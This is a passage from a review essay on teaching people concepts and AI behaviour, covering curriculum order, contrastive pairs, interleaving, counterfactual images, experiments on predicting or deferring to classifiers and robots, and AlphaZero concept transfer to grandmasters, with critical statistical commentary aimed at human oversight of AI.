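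Some of the apparent benefit of easy-to-hard order may come from showing more clear cases. In *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*, Hornsby and Love (2014) trained one group only on relatively unambiguous mammograms, without progressing to hard cases. As the title indicates, this training improved classification.

Starting with easy cases can also backfire if a simpler, wrong rule classifies them correctly. Roads and colleagues describe an experiment by Spiering and Ashby in which people classified striped patterns by a combination of stripe width and orientation. Those who started with hard patterns learned better, possibly because they had to abandon rules based on width or orientation alone. People also had to combine two features in the moving-dot experiment, but there the easy-first group did better. This may be because the easy dots were easy to see but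 still couldn't be classified by colour or direction alone.

### Rules before exceptions, and parts before wholes

Many trained systems probably follow a simple rule in most cases and depart from it in a few. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how to teach a rule with exceptions. They showed 207 people eight cartoon bugs that differed in wings, body pattern and antennae. One feature, such as the wings, correctly sorted six of the bugs into "good" and "bad", and the other two were exceptions.

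Everyone completed 240 training trials with feedback, a quarter of them on exceptions. For one group, the share of exceptions rose from zero to half during training. For a second group it stayed at a quarter, and for a third it fell to zero. On a test without feedback, 65 percent of the first group gave responses that fitted the full rule with its exceptions, compared with 44 percent of the second and 19 percent of the third.

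The groups also differed in how recently they had seen exceptions. Rubruck and colleagues checked whether this mattered with neural networks trained on the participants' own sequences. When they gave every network the same extra block at the end, the harm from the reverse order disappeared, but nearly two thirds of the benefit from starting with the rule remained. No human group had such a block. Starting with the rule probably helps people too, while the 19 percent may mostly reflect forgetting. The test also reused the eight training bugs, so people only had to remember the exceptions, not recognise new ones.

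In a second experiment with 1,027 people, some participants first practised a one-feature rule on different bugs, and others practised a rule that combined two features. Introducing exceptions gradually raised the share of people following the full rule from 42 to 79 percent after the one-feature practice, and from 51 to 73 percent after the two-feature practice. This order therefore helps most when people expect a simple rule, as overseers often will, but the teacher has to know the exceptions to use it.

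A curriculum can also break a task into parts. *Human curriculum learning of a cue combination task* (Mi and Summerfield, 2026) found that people who learned about one cue at a time were later better at judgements that combined several cues. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) tested a teaching sequence based on rules that a program had learned. The program learned a version of merge sort, which sorts items by repeatedly combining short sorted rows into longer ones. Once it had a rule for merging two rows, it could define sorting with three clauses instead of five.

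The participants arranged pictures of fruit by weight using a virtual balance. Half learned to merge two sorted rows before learning to sort a jumbled one, and half learned in the opposite order. Half of each group also saw explanations generated from the program's rules for merging. People who learned merging first scored significantly higher on sorting. The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting scores.

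The effect of order may be smaller than it appears. Everyone took the sorting test last, so people in the merging-first group had just practised sorting, while the others had worked on merging since their sorting practice. The researchers also analysed only 79 of their 124 participants, leaving out those whose scores on a reasoning test were far from the average.

Ai and colleagues also checked whether the pairs of fruit that people weighed matched the steps of known sorting methods. Among people who were taught merging first with explanations, only 2.5 percent of test answers matched merge sort, but 24 percent matched quicksort, which splits the items around a chosen one. People who were taught merging first without explanations used merge sort in 10 percent of their answers. The lesson may well have made people better at sorting, but few adopted the program's method.

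Breaking a task into parts fails when learners pick up a rule from one part that is false for the whole task. Strittmatter and colleagues designed one of their curricula to cause this, showing some participants mostly yellow dots at first and mostly blue dots later. The rule "up means the left key" is always right for yellow dots and always wrong for blue ones. This order impaired people's learning and had a similar effect on small neural networks. Nearly all the networks passed 65 percent accuracy by the end of training, but none did on the full test, and even long further training did not bring them above chance. High scores during such a lesson are therefore weak evidence that the learner has the concept.

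### What a contrastive pair isolates

When people in the fruit experiment practised merging, the feedback showed them a correct and an incorrect sequence of steps from the same starting point. This is a kind of contrastive pair, but every group saw it, so the experiment cannot show whether it helped. We can work out directly what such a pair rules out.

Suppose a filter blocks some emails, and the overseer notices four features: a link, urgent wording, an unknown sender and an attachment. The overseer assumes the filter blocks emails that have every feature in a particular set. There are 16 possible rules of this kind, including the one with an empty set, which would block every email. A blocked email with all four features fits all 16 rules.

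If the next example is an allowed email with none of the features, it eliminates only the rule that blocks everything, leaving 15 rules. If the next example is instead the first email with the link removed, and the filter allows it, it eliminates the eight rules that do not require a link, leaving eight that do. These two examples do not show that a link is enough to block an email. A third example, a blocked email whose only feature is a link, leaves "block links" as the only rule.

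This advantage depends on what the overseer assumes about the form of the rule. If the overseer considered all 65,536 ways to block or allow the 16 combinations of features, any two different examples would leave exactly a quarter of them possible. But under any assumption, the overseer can tell from the contrastive pair that the link made the difference in this email, something they could not learn about any feature from two emails that differ in all four.

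A finding from one pair of emails may not hold for others. If the filter only blocks links from unknown senders, removing the link from a colleague's email changes nothing. The two emails must also match in every other respect. If removing the link makes the email much shorter, the filter may have reacted to its length.

The allowed email is a *near miss*, a case that only just fails to belong. Near misses teach a lot to a learner who can see the difference. Suppose a concept's members are the cases above 0.5 on a scale, and the learner judges each position with a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.05. The learner will perceive a non-member at 0.49 and a member at 0.51 in the wrong order about 39 percent of the time, so the labels will seem reversed. The learner may also attribute the labels to a visible but irrelevant difference. With cases at 0.3 and 0.7, the learner almost never misorders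 them. Starting with a wide contrast and narrowing it is therefore sensible even if the learner already knows which scale matters.

### Mixing categories

A teacher can also create contrast by alternating categories. *Interleaving* mixes examples of different categories, while *blocking* shows all the examples of one category before moving to the next. Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, had people study six landscapes by each of twelve painters, with some painters' works blocked and others' interleaved. People were better at identifying new works by the painters whose works had been interleaved. Yet most rated blocking as more effective, even after taking the test. Asking overseers which lesson taught them more is therefore a poor way to choose between lessons.

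Interleaving also spaces out each painter's works, and spacing alone can help memory. In *Learning Painting Styles*, Kang and Pashler (2012) tested whether spacing explains the benefit of interleaving by adding gaps between works by the same painter without mixing in other painters. The gaps did not produce that benefit, which suggests that interleaving helps because it contrasts the painters.

*Similarity Matters*, a meta-analysis of 59 studies (Brunmair and Richter, 2019), found that interleaving raised scores by 0.42 standard deviations on average. The effect was 0.67 for paintings and 0.34 for mathematical tasks, but for lists of words, blocking was better by 0.39. Interleaving helped more when the categories resembled each other and when the members of each category varied more. It is thus most useful when the difficulty is telling categories apart. If the categories are easy to distinguish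 and the learner has to find out what the members of each one share, blocking may work better.

### Counterfactual pairs of images

Removing a link from an email is easy, but photographs of two bird species also differ in pose, light and background. Researchers have used neural networks to find the differences that distinguish the species. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) start with two photographs that a network assigns to different species. Their method looks for a small region of the first photograph that can be replaced with a region of the second so that the network changes its answer to the second species. The learner sees both photographs with these regions marked.

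In one test, people learning to distinguish bird species averaged about 79 percent accuracy with these pairs, 74 percent with ordinary heat maps and 71 percent with no explanation. The test was small, so these differences could be due to chance. *SCOUT* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2020) computes the marked regions much faster by combining heat maps for the two species instead of searching through possible replacements. In its teaching experiment, average accuracy rose from chance to 95 percent.

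A pair of regions is useful only if the learner can tell what to compare. A method that matches regions freely may pair one bird's wing with another bird's head. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) required both regions to show the same body part. They found that people learned bird species better from the resulting pairs than from those of earlier methods.

Newer methods generate the second image. *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to change only what is needed to move a picture into another category. People learned to distinguish similar categories better from these pairs than from more traditional teaching materials. Anyone with access to a classifier can run the altered picture through it and record its actual decision, so the example need not be false in the way a wrongly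 labeled one is.

Still, a generated image can mislead a learner about the category. Talbot and colleagues found that strongly enhanced pictures of harmless moles all tended to become smooth, uniform blobs. This makes the contrast with melanoma clearer but hides how varied harmless moles are. A learner who expects smooth blobs may mistake an ordinary, irregular mole for a melanoma.

These pairs are promising for oversight because they show which changes alter the network's answer, whether or not those changes matter to a biologist. If a network relies on the branches behind a bird, a good counterfactual pair should mark the branches. But the bird experiments, like the earlier ones with butterflies and retinas, scored people's responses against the true categories rather than the network's answers.

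## Experiments on teaching people to predict an AI system

In contrast, Yang, Vong and colleagues scored people's responses against a network's own answers in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*. They told 631 crowd workers that a robot had learned to classify photographs but sometimes made mistakes. The workers predicted which of two categories the robot would choose for each of 150 photographs, without ever learning whether they were right. The "robot" was a version of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier.

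The classifier was right about 50 of the photographs and wrong about the other 100. For the wrong ones, the two options were the true category and the classifier's answer. For example, one photograph showed a barn that the classifier had labelled "flagpole". Someone who recognised every object and assumed that the classifier did too would therefore have a fidelity of 33 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing at random.

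The table compares people who saw only the photograph and the two category names with people who also saw two chosen examples of each category and a heat map on every picture. The figures are percentages.

| | No help (76 people) | Full explanations (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's correct answers that people predicted | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Classifier's errors that people predicted | 32.5 | 44.0 |
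| All answers (fidelity) | 49.8 | 55.0 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Without help, people mostly behaved as if the classifier recognised whatever they recognised, which the researchers call *belief projection*. The evidence for this is indirect, because nobody asked participants what they thought each photograph showed, but one pattern supports it strongly. Seven other people rated whether they could tell each pair of categories apart. The more familiar a pair was by this measure, the better participants predicted the classifier's correct answers and the worse they predicted its errors.

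### Examples and heat maps had different effects

The researchers used fifteen versions of the task, with different combinations of help, to separate the effect of the examples from that of the heat maps. They chose the examples by Bayesian teaching. For each photograph, software calculated how likely each of about a million sets of four examples was to lead a simulated learner to the classifier's answer. Some participants saw helpful sets, defined as those with a probability above 80 percent. Others saw sets that the researchers call random, although their probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, so about a fifth of these sets should have pushed the simulated learner strongly towards the wrong prediction.

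When the classifier was right, people who saw helpful sets had about twice the odds of predicting its answer as people who saw the mixed sets, but there was no significant difference when it was wrong. Some of the benefit on correct answers may be due to misleading sets making the mixed group's predictions worse. Across all the versions, showing examples was not significantly better than showing none.

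The heat maps had the opposite effect, raising the odds of predicting an error by about half but cutting the odds of predicting a correct answer by over 40 percent. To make each map, the software covered the picture with 1,000 random soft-edged masks and averaged them, giving more weight to masks that left the chosen label likely. On the barn photograph, the map drew attention away from the building and towards its weathervane, which suggests that the model may choose a label other than "barn".

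The examples probably failed on errors because the simulated learner was a copy of the classifier, with the same features, and learned the two categories from the four examples. If the classifier mistakes a certain barn for a flagpole, some photographs of flagpoles will have features similar to that barn's, and these will lead the copy to the same mistake. A person who looks at two flagpoles and two barns gets a clearer idea of the difference, and becomes more confident that the misclassified picture shows a barn. As in the experiments by Sucholutsky and colleagues, the teacher relied on similarities that the learner did not see.

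The simulated learner predicted people's responses when the classifier was right. On those photographs, the sets it rated as misleading lowered people's fidelity. On photographs the classifier got wrong, the learner's ratings were unrelated to how well people did.

People were also poor at noticing which examples were misleading, so an overseer who received bad examples would often not realise it. In a second experiment, 74 people saw a photograph with its category and two pairs of examples, and picked the pair they thought had influenced the classifier more. They chose the helpful pair over a random one 53 percent of the time and over a misleading one 64 percent of the time.

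### Better prediction or more suspicion

The overall gain in fidelity depends on the unusually high share of errors in the experiment. Suppose the classifier gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and people predict each kind of decision as well as they did in the experiment. Without help, they would foresee about 33 of the errors and wrongly expect an error in about 133 of the correct decisions. With full explanations, they would foresee about 44 errors but wrongly expect about 190, so their fidelity would fall from 80 to 75 percent. At these rates, explanations raise fidelity only if the classifier is wrong more than about 36 percent of the time.

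An overseer may still prefer the second result, because missing an error can do far more harm than checking a correct decision. But the overseer's warnings would be no more reliable with explanations, since about 20 percent of the predicted errors would be real without explanations and 19 percent with them.

The explanations may mainly have made people more suspicious. If the people without help had changed some of their predictions to "error" at random, until they wrongly predicted errors for 21 percent of the classifier's correct answers, they would have predicted 38 percent of the actual errors. If they had started with the photographs that already looked doubtful to them, they would have predicted about 42 percent, according to a standard statistical model of such judgements. People with explanations predicted 44 percent. This rough calculation, based on group averages, suggests that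 the explanations did little to improve people's understanding of which photographs the classifier gets wrong. A useful comparison group would have been told only that the classifier got two thirds of the pictures wrong.

A further problem for oversight is that the software used the classifier's answer for each photograph to choose the helpful examples and draw the heat map. An overseer who has that answer can read it instead of predicting it. Overseers need to know what the classifier will do on cases it has not yet handled, but the experiment did not test people on new photographs without explanations. The results therefore show how well an explanation of one decision conveys that decision, but not whether people can learn a classifier's general habits this way.

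### Teaching people when to rely on an AI system

Someone who works with an AI system may only need to predict whether its answers will be better than their own, not exactly what it will answer. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) chose examples to teach people to make this prediction, and tested them on new cases.

Their method starts from a set of past cases with known answers. For each case, it works out whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right, and the lesson is to rely on that one. In the learner model, the person remembers each teaching example along with a region of similar cases around it. If a new case falls inside one region, the person applies the lesson of that example. If it falls inside several, the closer examples count for more. Outside these regions, the person keeps their old habits.

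The teacher picks exemplars one at a time, along with the size of each region. At every step it adds the exemplar and region that would most reduce the joint mistakes of the person and the AI. In the strict version, all the past cases in a region must call for the same decision. The researchers prove that the strict version then satisfies

$$L(D_m)\ \le\ \Bigl(1-\frac1e\Bigr)L(D^*)+\frac1e\,L(\varnothing)$$

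where $L(D_m)$ is the loss, or number of mistakes, after $m$ chosen exemplars, $L(D^*)$ is the loss after the best possible set of the same size, and $L(\varnothing)$ is the loss with no teaching. If an untaught person would make 30 mistakes and the best lesson would reduce them to 10, this lesson reduces them to 17 or fewer.

A lesson has four steps for each exemplar. The person first answers the question. They then see the correct answer, the AI's answer and whether they should have relied on the AI. Next, they see two contrasting cases, one just inside the region and one just outside it, along with words typical of the region. Finally, they write down a rule, such as "the AI is bad at chemistry and flowers, but not at geology". These notes stay on the screen during the test.

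Mozannar and colleagues tried this on 150 crowd workers, who answered questions about short passages from Wikipedia. The researchers simulated the AI because they had examined a real model and found only a few small regions where it tended to fail. The simulated AI was always right on some of eleven topics, such as football, and always wrong on the others. One group learned from nine examples chosen by the method, and another from 18 chosen by LIME, the explanation technique from the husky experiment, which marks the words that mattered most. Both groups then answered 15 new questions. They could press a button to let the AI answer for them, but couldn't see its answer first. A third group had no lesson but could see the AI's answer before deciding.

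The table gives scores out of 100 for how closely the words of each final answer matched the correct one.

| | Chosen exemplars | LIME examples | No lesson, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions people left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |

The people who learned from chosen exemplars did significantly better than both other groups on the questions they answered themselves. On the questions they left to the AI, they scored 50.7%, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. That is hard to distinguish from chance, because the AI was right about seven of the 15 questions, so someone who left questions to it at random would score 46.7% on average. The group seems to have become better at choosing which questions to answer themselves, but there is little sign that they learned when the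 AI was reliable.

The experiment had no group that received neither the lesson nor the AI's answers, so it cannot show how much the lesson improved overall scores. The comparison with LIME is fairer, although the LIME group also saw no contrasting cases or list of typical words. In the chosen-exemplar group, 25 of 50 people wrote down the right lessons, compared with 14 of 50 in the LIME group.

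Among people who received chosen exemplars, those who wrote accurate lessons scored 62.8 overall, and the rest scored 53.5. Careful workers would probably do better on both the lessons and the questions, so the lessons may not have caused the difference. Even the people who wrote accurate lessons scored only 53.4 on the questions they left to the AI. That score would have been far higher if they had always followed correct lessons about the topics. Mozannar and colleagues observe that people often ignored their own rules. They also suggest that some people may have left questions to the AI because pressing the button took less effort than marking an answer they already knew.

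The method may work better than this result indicates. In simulations, an untaught learner was 16.7 percentage points less accurate than one with perfect knowledge of when to rely on the AI. Teaching with 30 exemplars reduced the gap to 6.4 points when they were chosen using information about where the learner tended to make mistakes, but only to 13.5 points without it. The lesson for human participants used no information about their mistakes or habits. For real overseers, past decisions could provide this information.

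### Typical cases, exceptions and irrelevant features

The strict version of this method has trouble with exceptions. Suppose an AI system is reliable on 190 of 200 questions about football, and the ten exceptions are scattered among the rest. The teacher can divide the topic into many small regions, which requires many exemplars, or treat it as one region with 95 percent agreement, which teaches the person to trust the system on the ten exceptions as well.

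Another approach is to show typical cases, called *prototypes*, together with cases that the prototypes represent badly. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo argued for this in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (2016). For an overseer, though, an unusual case is only useful if the system's behaviour on it is also surprising. An overseer learns much more about a classifier's mistakes from an ordinary photograph of a husky on snow that the classifier labels "wolf" than from a photograph of a wolf in a bathtub that it labels correctly.

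The most informative exceptions are the answers the learner would predict wrongly after seeing the prototypes. The teacher can find these by quizzing the learner, as in the interactive method of Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues. A lesson with ten prototypes and ten exceptions could lead the learner to expect errors half the time, so the teacher should state how common the exceptions are. The experiments with cartoon bugs suggest introducing exceptions gradually, after the learner knows the main rule.

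A teacher can tell people which features to ignore instead of relying only on examples. *Machine Teaching for Explainable AI* (2022), a master's thesis, describes a suitable test case. It aims to explain a neural network that has learned a logical rule about which letters appear in a small image. A learner might think that the letters' size, position or angle also matters, so a teacher could say to ignore those features. The thesis uses a simple language to describe the images and looks at ways to measure how complicated a rule seems to people.

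How much it helps to rule these features out depends on how the examples are chosen. Suppose the network's output is "yes" whenever A and B are both present, and the learner also considers ten irrelevant yes-or-no features. As with the loan files, two "yes" images that differ in all ten are enough to rule them out. If the "yes" images are drawn at random, and each irrelevant feature is equally likely to be present or absent, the chance that a given feature is the same in all $n$ images is $2^{1-n}$. It then takes nine images for a 95 percent chance that all ten have varied. Telling the learner to ignore the irrelevant features would therefore save about seven images when examples are random, but hardly any when a good teacher picks them. People may benefit more from being told than this calculation suggests, since they can overlook a feature that varies or forget an earlier image.

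Telling people to ignore a feature is risky because the teacher may be wrong about whether the network uses it. The people who build a network often know which features ought to be irrelevant, but the network may use them anyway. An overseer told that backgrounds do not matter would have found it harder to discover that the husky classifier relied on snow. Before telling people to ignore a feature, the teacher should change it in many images and check that the network's outputs stay the same.

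### Predicting what a robot will do

A robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. In *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2022), 24 people learned the policies of three simulated robots. One robot carried out rescue tasks in a fixed order of priority, one drove through a room with numbered doors, and one picked waste off a conveyor belt.

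For each robot, participants had 25 examples of a situation and the robot's action in it. They learned about one robot from examples that an existing algorithm chose, and about another by setting up situations themselves and seeing what the robot would do. For the remaining robot, they could divide the 25 examples between the two methods. The researchers varied which method went with which robot. Participants then took an exam in which they predicted the robot's action in 20 new situations, which measured fidelity directly.

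In the mixed method, the teaching software kept a list of 24 to 32 policies that the person might think the robot followed. It used Bayes' rule to estimate how an example would change the person's beliefs, and planned several examples ahead. The researchers built the list by shuffling the importance of the robot's actual goals. A person might have a theory that isn't on the list, for instance that the robot avoids going backwards.

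People predicted 75 percent of the actions correctly on average, and their scores did not differ significantly between the teaching methods (p = 0.17). The largest gap was for the waste robot, where people scored 90 percent with the mixed method and 68 percent with examples from the existing algorithm. But this was the most favourable of the three comparisons, and only eight people learned that robot by each method. The mixed method also used a different algorithm to choose its examples, so even a real difference might not come from letting people ask questions.

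People who set up all the situations themselves did about as well as those who used the mixed method. Qian and Unhelkar suggest that people may know what they are unsure about better than the software can estimate it. One participant described using these situations to test theories about the robot's priorities. This is encouraging for overseers who can run a system on their own inputs, but people cannot deliberately test a possibility they have not thought of. If the robot behaved strangely only when a certain rare object was present, a person would need luck or a well-informed teacher to find out.

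The number of situations a robot can face is a poor guide to how hard its policy is to learn. The waste robot had about 80,000 possible situations, but many people quickly understood it. The robot in the room with doors had only 400, and many people found it the hardest of the three. It entered the nearest odd-numbered door, avoided even-numbered ones and sometimes drove backwards. Belief projection may explain the difference, since people can guess most of a sensible policy from their own idea of what to do, but have to learn an odd one from the examples. Trained neural networks may well have many such odd rules.

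### When explanations make learners worse

Extra help can also interfere with learning. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) had a program learn winning strategies for noughts and crosses, then tried to teach them to people. The program's moves were also the best moves, so each person's score measured both how well they played and how closely they followed the program.

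Most adults already know noughts and crosses, and the explanations had no consistent effect in three groups who played it. The researchers therefore disguised it as a game about capturing territory on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource, and these winning sets correspond exactly to the lines on a noughts and crosses board. Participants chose moves in 15 positions, practised on nine others, and then chose moves in versions of the original 15. During practice, everyone learned which move was correct, and half also saw the program's reasons in words and pictures.

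For positions that a player can win in two moves, the program's short rule was to make a move that leaves the player with two threats and the opponent with none. Among 58 crowd workers with middling initial scores, those who saw the explanations did better on these positions afterwards than those who did not (p = 0.028). For positions that take three moves to win, the rule was much longer, and people's scores fell after they saw the explanations (p = 0.005). For positions that take one move, the explanations made no difference.

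Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation has to pass two tests. It must be simple enough to learn, and using it must take less mental effort than solving the problem without it. A rule for winning in one move fails the second test, because players can simply look for the winning territory. For the first test, the researchers count the programs that a learner would have to search through:

$$m^{n}\,p^{(1+j)n}$$

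Here $n$ is the number of clauses in the program, $m$ is the number of templates for a clause, $p$ is the number of basic concepts, and $j$ is the largest number of conditions in a clause. In this game, $m=4$, $p=2$ and $j=2$, so there are 32 possibilities for each clause. There are therefore 1,024 possible programs with two clauses, about a million with four, and about 34 billion with seven, which is the number of clauses in the three-move rule.

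The researchers concluded from people's written descriptions of their own strategies that the crowd workers could manage about two clauses and a group of students about four. The three-move rule exceeds both limits. This account fits the results, but the limits were estimated from the same experiments they are meant to explain, so it still needs an independent test. The long explanations may also have hurt people's performance in other ways, for example by taking attention away from working out the positions.

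An expert can write a short sentence to explain a concept, but writing one for every concept in a large model would take too long. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tested explanations written by language models. A program first learned how to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. As with questions about the loan cut-off, the best test divides the possibilities most evenly. With eight equally likely faults, a test that separates four from four gives one bit of information, while one that separates one from seven gives only 0.54 bits on average. Language models then turned the program into explanations for people.

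The researchers analysed results from 144 people, of whom 40 practised without explanations, 62 saw the language models' explanations and 42 saw short ones by experts. Everyone then chose tests for new circuits, for blocked water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list. The three groups did not differ significantly on any task. Among the 56 people who did best on their first question, the experts' explanations led to higher scores on circuits than the language models' explanations or no explanations. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the main result, so further research would need to confirm it.

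The models that wrote these explanations, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025, and current models might do better. The more lasting finding is that grades from language models did not predict whether people would learn from the explanations. The researchers had used language models beforehand to grade the explanations for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. These explanations scored higher than the hand-made ones from earlier experiments, including the island game. The grades did not reflect the value of brevity, which may be why they did not predict learning.

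### Simulated learners in place of people

Testing lessons on a simulated learner saves the time and money of trials with people, which matters because a teacher may need to compare thousands of possible lessons. But a simulated learner can make a lesson look much better than it is. In another of Mozannar and colleagues' simulations, four exemplars raised accuracy at sorting small photographs from 91.0 to 96.3 percent, but that learner followed the learner model exactly, unlike the crowd workers.

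The copy of the classifier in Yang and colleagues' experiment failed in a way that matters more for oversight. In cases where the classifier was wrong, the copy rated the sets of examples meant to be helpful as likely to work, but they made no significant difference to people. A model from the same family as the system under study, trained on similar data, could easily share that system's errors. It would then learn the system's odd rules more easily than people would, and rate a lesson as excellent when no human could follow it.

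A small human trial can reveal this problem if the researchers report results on the system's errors separately. Suppose a system is right 90 percent of the time, and a simulated learner matches people's responses on all of those cases but on only half of the errors. It would agree with people 95 percent of the time overall, which would make it seem good enough to replace them. To estimate agreement on the errors to within about ten percentage points, researchers need roughly 100 human responses to errors. This would take about 1,000 cases if they sampled decisions at random, but only 100 if they selected the errors in advance.

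## Teaching people concepts that only the model has

A simulated learner can also help decide which concepts are worth teaching. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used one to screen candidate concepts from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. They then tried to teach some of the concepts that passed to four of the world's best players. Nobody had a name for these concepts or knew in advance what they would be, and an overseer may face the same situation with a model's internal concepts.

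AlphaZero trained without any human games, but McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, could predict the values of many human chess concepts from its activations. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85 percent accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 percent. Concepts that people lack are therefore more likely to be in the deeper layers.

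### Finding a concept in the network

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these numbers to explore possible continuations and settles on one line of play.

Schut and colleagues compare this chosen line with a line that the search rated lower. Write $z_t^+$ for the activations of one layer after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z_t^-$ for the activations after $t$ moves of the rejected one. The researchers look for a vector $v$ that solves

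$$\min_v\ \|v\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad v\cdot z_t^+\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^-\ \text{ for all } t\le T$$

The product $v\cdot z$ multiplies each activation by the matching entry of $v$ and adds up the results. It acts as a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position. The term $\|v\|_1$ is the total size of the entries, and minimising it pushes most of them to zero. If a layer had only three activations, with values 4, 1 and 2 on the chosen line and 1, 1 and 3 on the rejected one, the cheapest vector would use only the first activation, where the chosen line leads by most. (Read literally, a vector of zeros also satisfies the formula, so in practice the scores have to differ by some positive margin.)

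The researchers reverse the inequality for plans meant to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. They skip pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary. They also add rejected lines that branch off one or more moves later, which gives the vector more comparisons to satisfy.

Even so, finding such a vector proves little. One of the layers they searched has 16,384 activations, so a hundred inequalities would leave an enormous number of solutions, most of which would fit only that one position. A vector can also separate the chosen line from the rejected ones without influencing the choice, if it tracks some by-product of better play. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many of their vectors represent known concepts or apply to a single position.

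They narrowed the search in two ways. First, they used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates chess players, so the stronger one would score about 61 percent of the points against the weaker. The differences between them reflect what AlphaZero learned late in training.

Second, they looked for layers in which AlphaZero's games produce more varied activations than grandmasters' games do. In layer 19, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, and those from grandmasters' games spanned 7,857. In layer 23, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw descriptions of the positions spanned nearly the same number for both (728 and 730), so the extra variety arises inside the network. This is consistent with AlphaZero using concepts absent from human chess, but unusual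 positions could also produce extra directions without any new concept.

### Screening concepts with a student network

For each vector, the researchers looked for other positions in which it also scored AlphaZero's chosen line above a rejected one. These positions are the concept's exemplars, and AlphaZero's move in each is the solution.

The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training. For each concept, the researchers took the latest version that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20 percent of the test positions. They trained it to match the finished program's move probabilities on some of the exemplars, then counted how often the two chose the same move on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

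The student learned a concept's exemplars much faster from other exemplars than from random positions. Fifty passes through a small set brought it to a level that AlphaZero's ordinary training had taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps to reach. But training on exemplars also improved its play in random positions more than training on random positions did. If the exemplars taught only a specific concept, the opposite result would be more likely. They may be unusually instructive chess positions, which would also help a human player who didn't learn the concept.

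This step removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. Schut and colleagues link this figure to the 20 percent requirement, so some concepts may have been removed because no saved version was a suitable student, rather than because a student failed to learn them.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers rebuilt each vector from a limited number of the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of directions in human games. They repeated this with different numbers of directions and kept the vector if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error every time. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Out of 10,000 candidates, about 240 would pass the first filter and 175 would pass both.

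A concept is novel in this sense if AlphaZero's representations of human games express it less well than its representations of its own games. Grandmasters might therefore already know a concept that counts as novel, but rarely reach positions where it applies. Schut and colleagues accept that any new concept will resemble older ones, such as sacrificing a piece for a long-term advantage. They see the novelty in when and how AlphaZero applies them.

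The student shares its architecture and early training with its teacher, much as the simulated learner in Yang, Vong and colleagues' experiment was a copy of the classifier. That copy predicted people's responses badly where it mattered most. The chess researchers tested people on concepts that passed the filter but on none that it rejected, so we can't tell whether the filter picked out what people can learn. The trial also doesn't indicate how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, since it began with fewer than one in fifty of the candidates. For an overseer, the concepts that fail such a filter may be more worrying than those that pass.

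### The trial with four grandmasters

All four grandmasters held or had held world championship titles. Each received three or four concepts, different from the others', with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They solved puzzles unaided in the first phase, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play in the second, and solved new puzzles for the same concepts in the third. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or third phase at random and never labelled them by concept.

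| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44 percent, or 7 of 16 puzzles. Either way, this player solved one more puzzle than before.

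If every puzzle were an independent trial, luck alone would produce an overall gap this large about 3 percent of the time. Much of the gap comes from the first grandmaster. The other three together went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, which could easily be chance.

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error is too small, because any set of whole-number changes with this pattern and average has a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain would still be statistically significant at 0.32, but by a much smaller margin.

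A larger problem is that the trial had no control group. The student network's results were compared with those from training on positions unrelated to the concept, but the grandmasters' results had no such comparison. If a second group of grandmasters had spent the middle phase on AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated difficult positions, we could tell whether the exemplars taught specific concepts or just got players used to AlphaZero's style.

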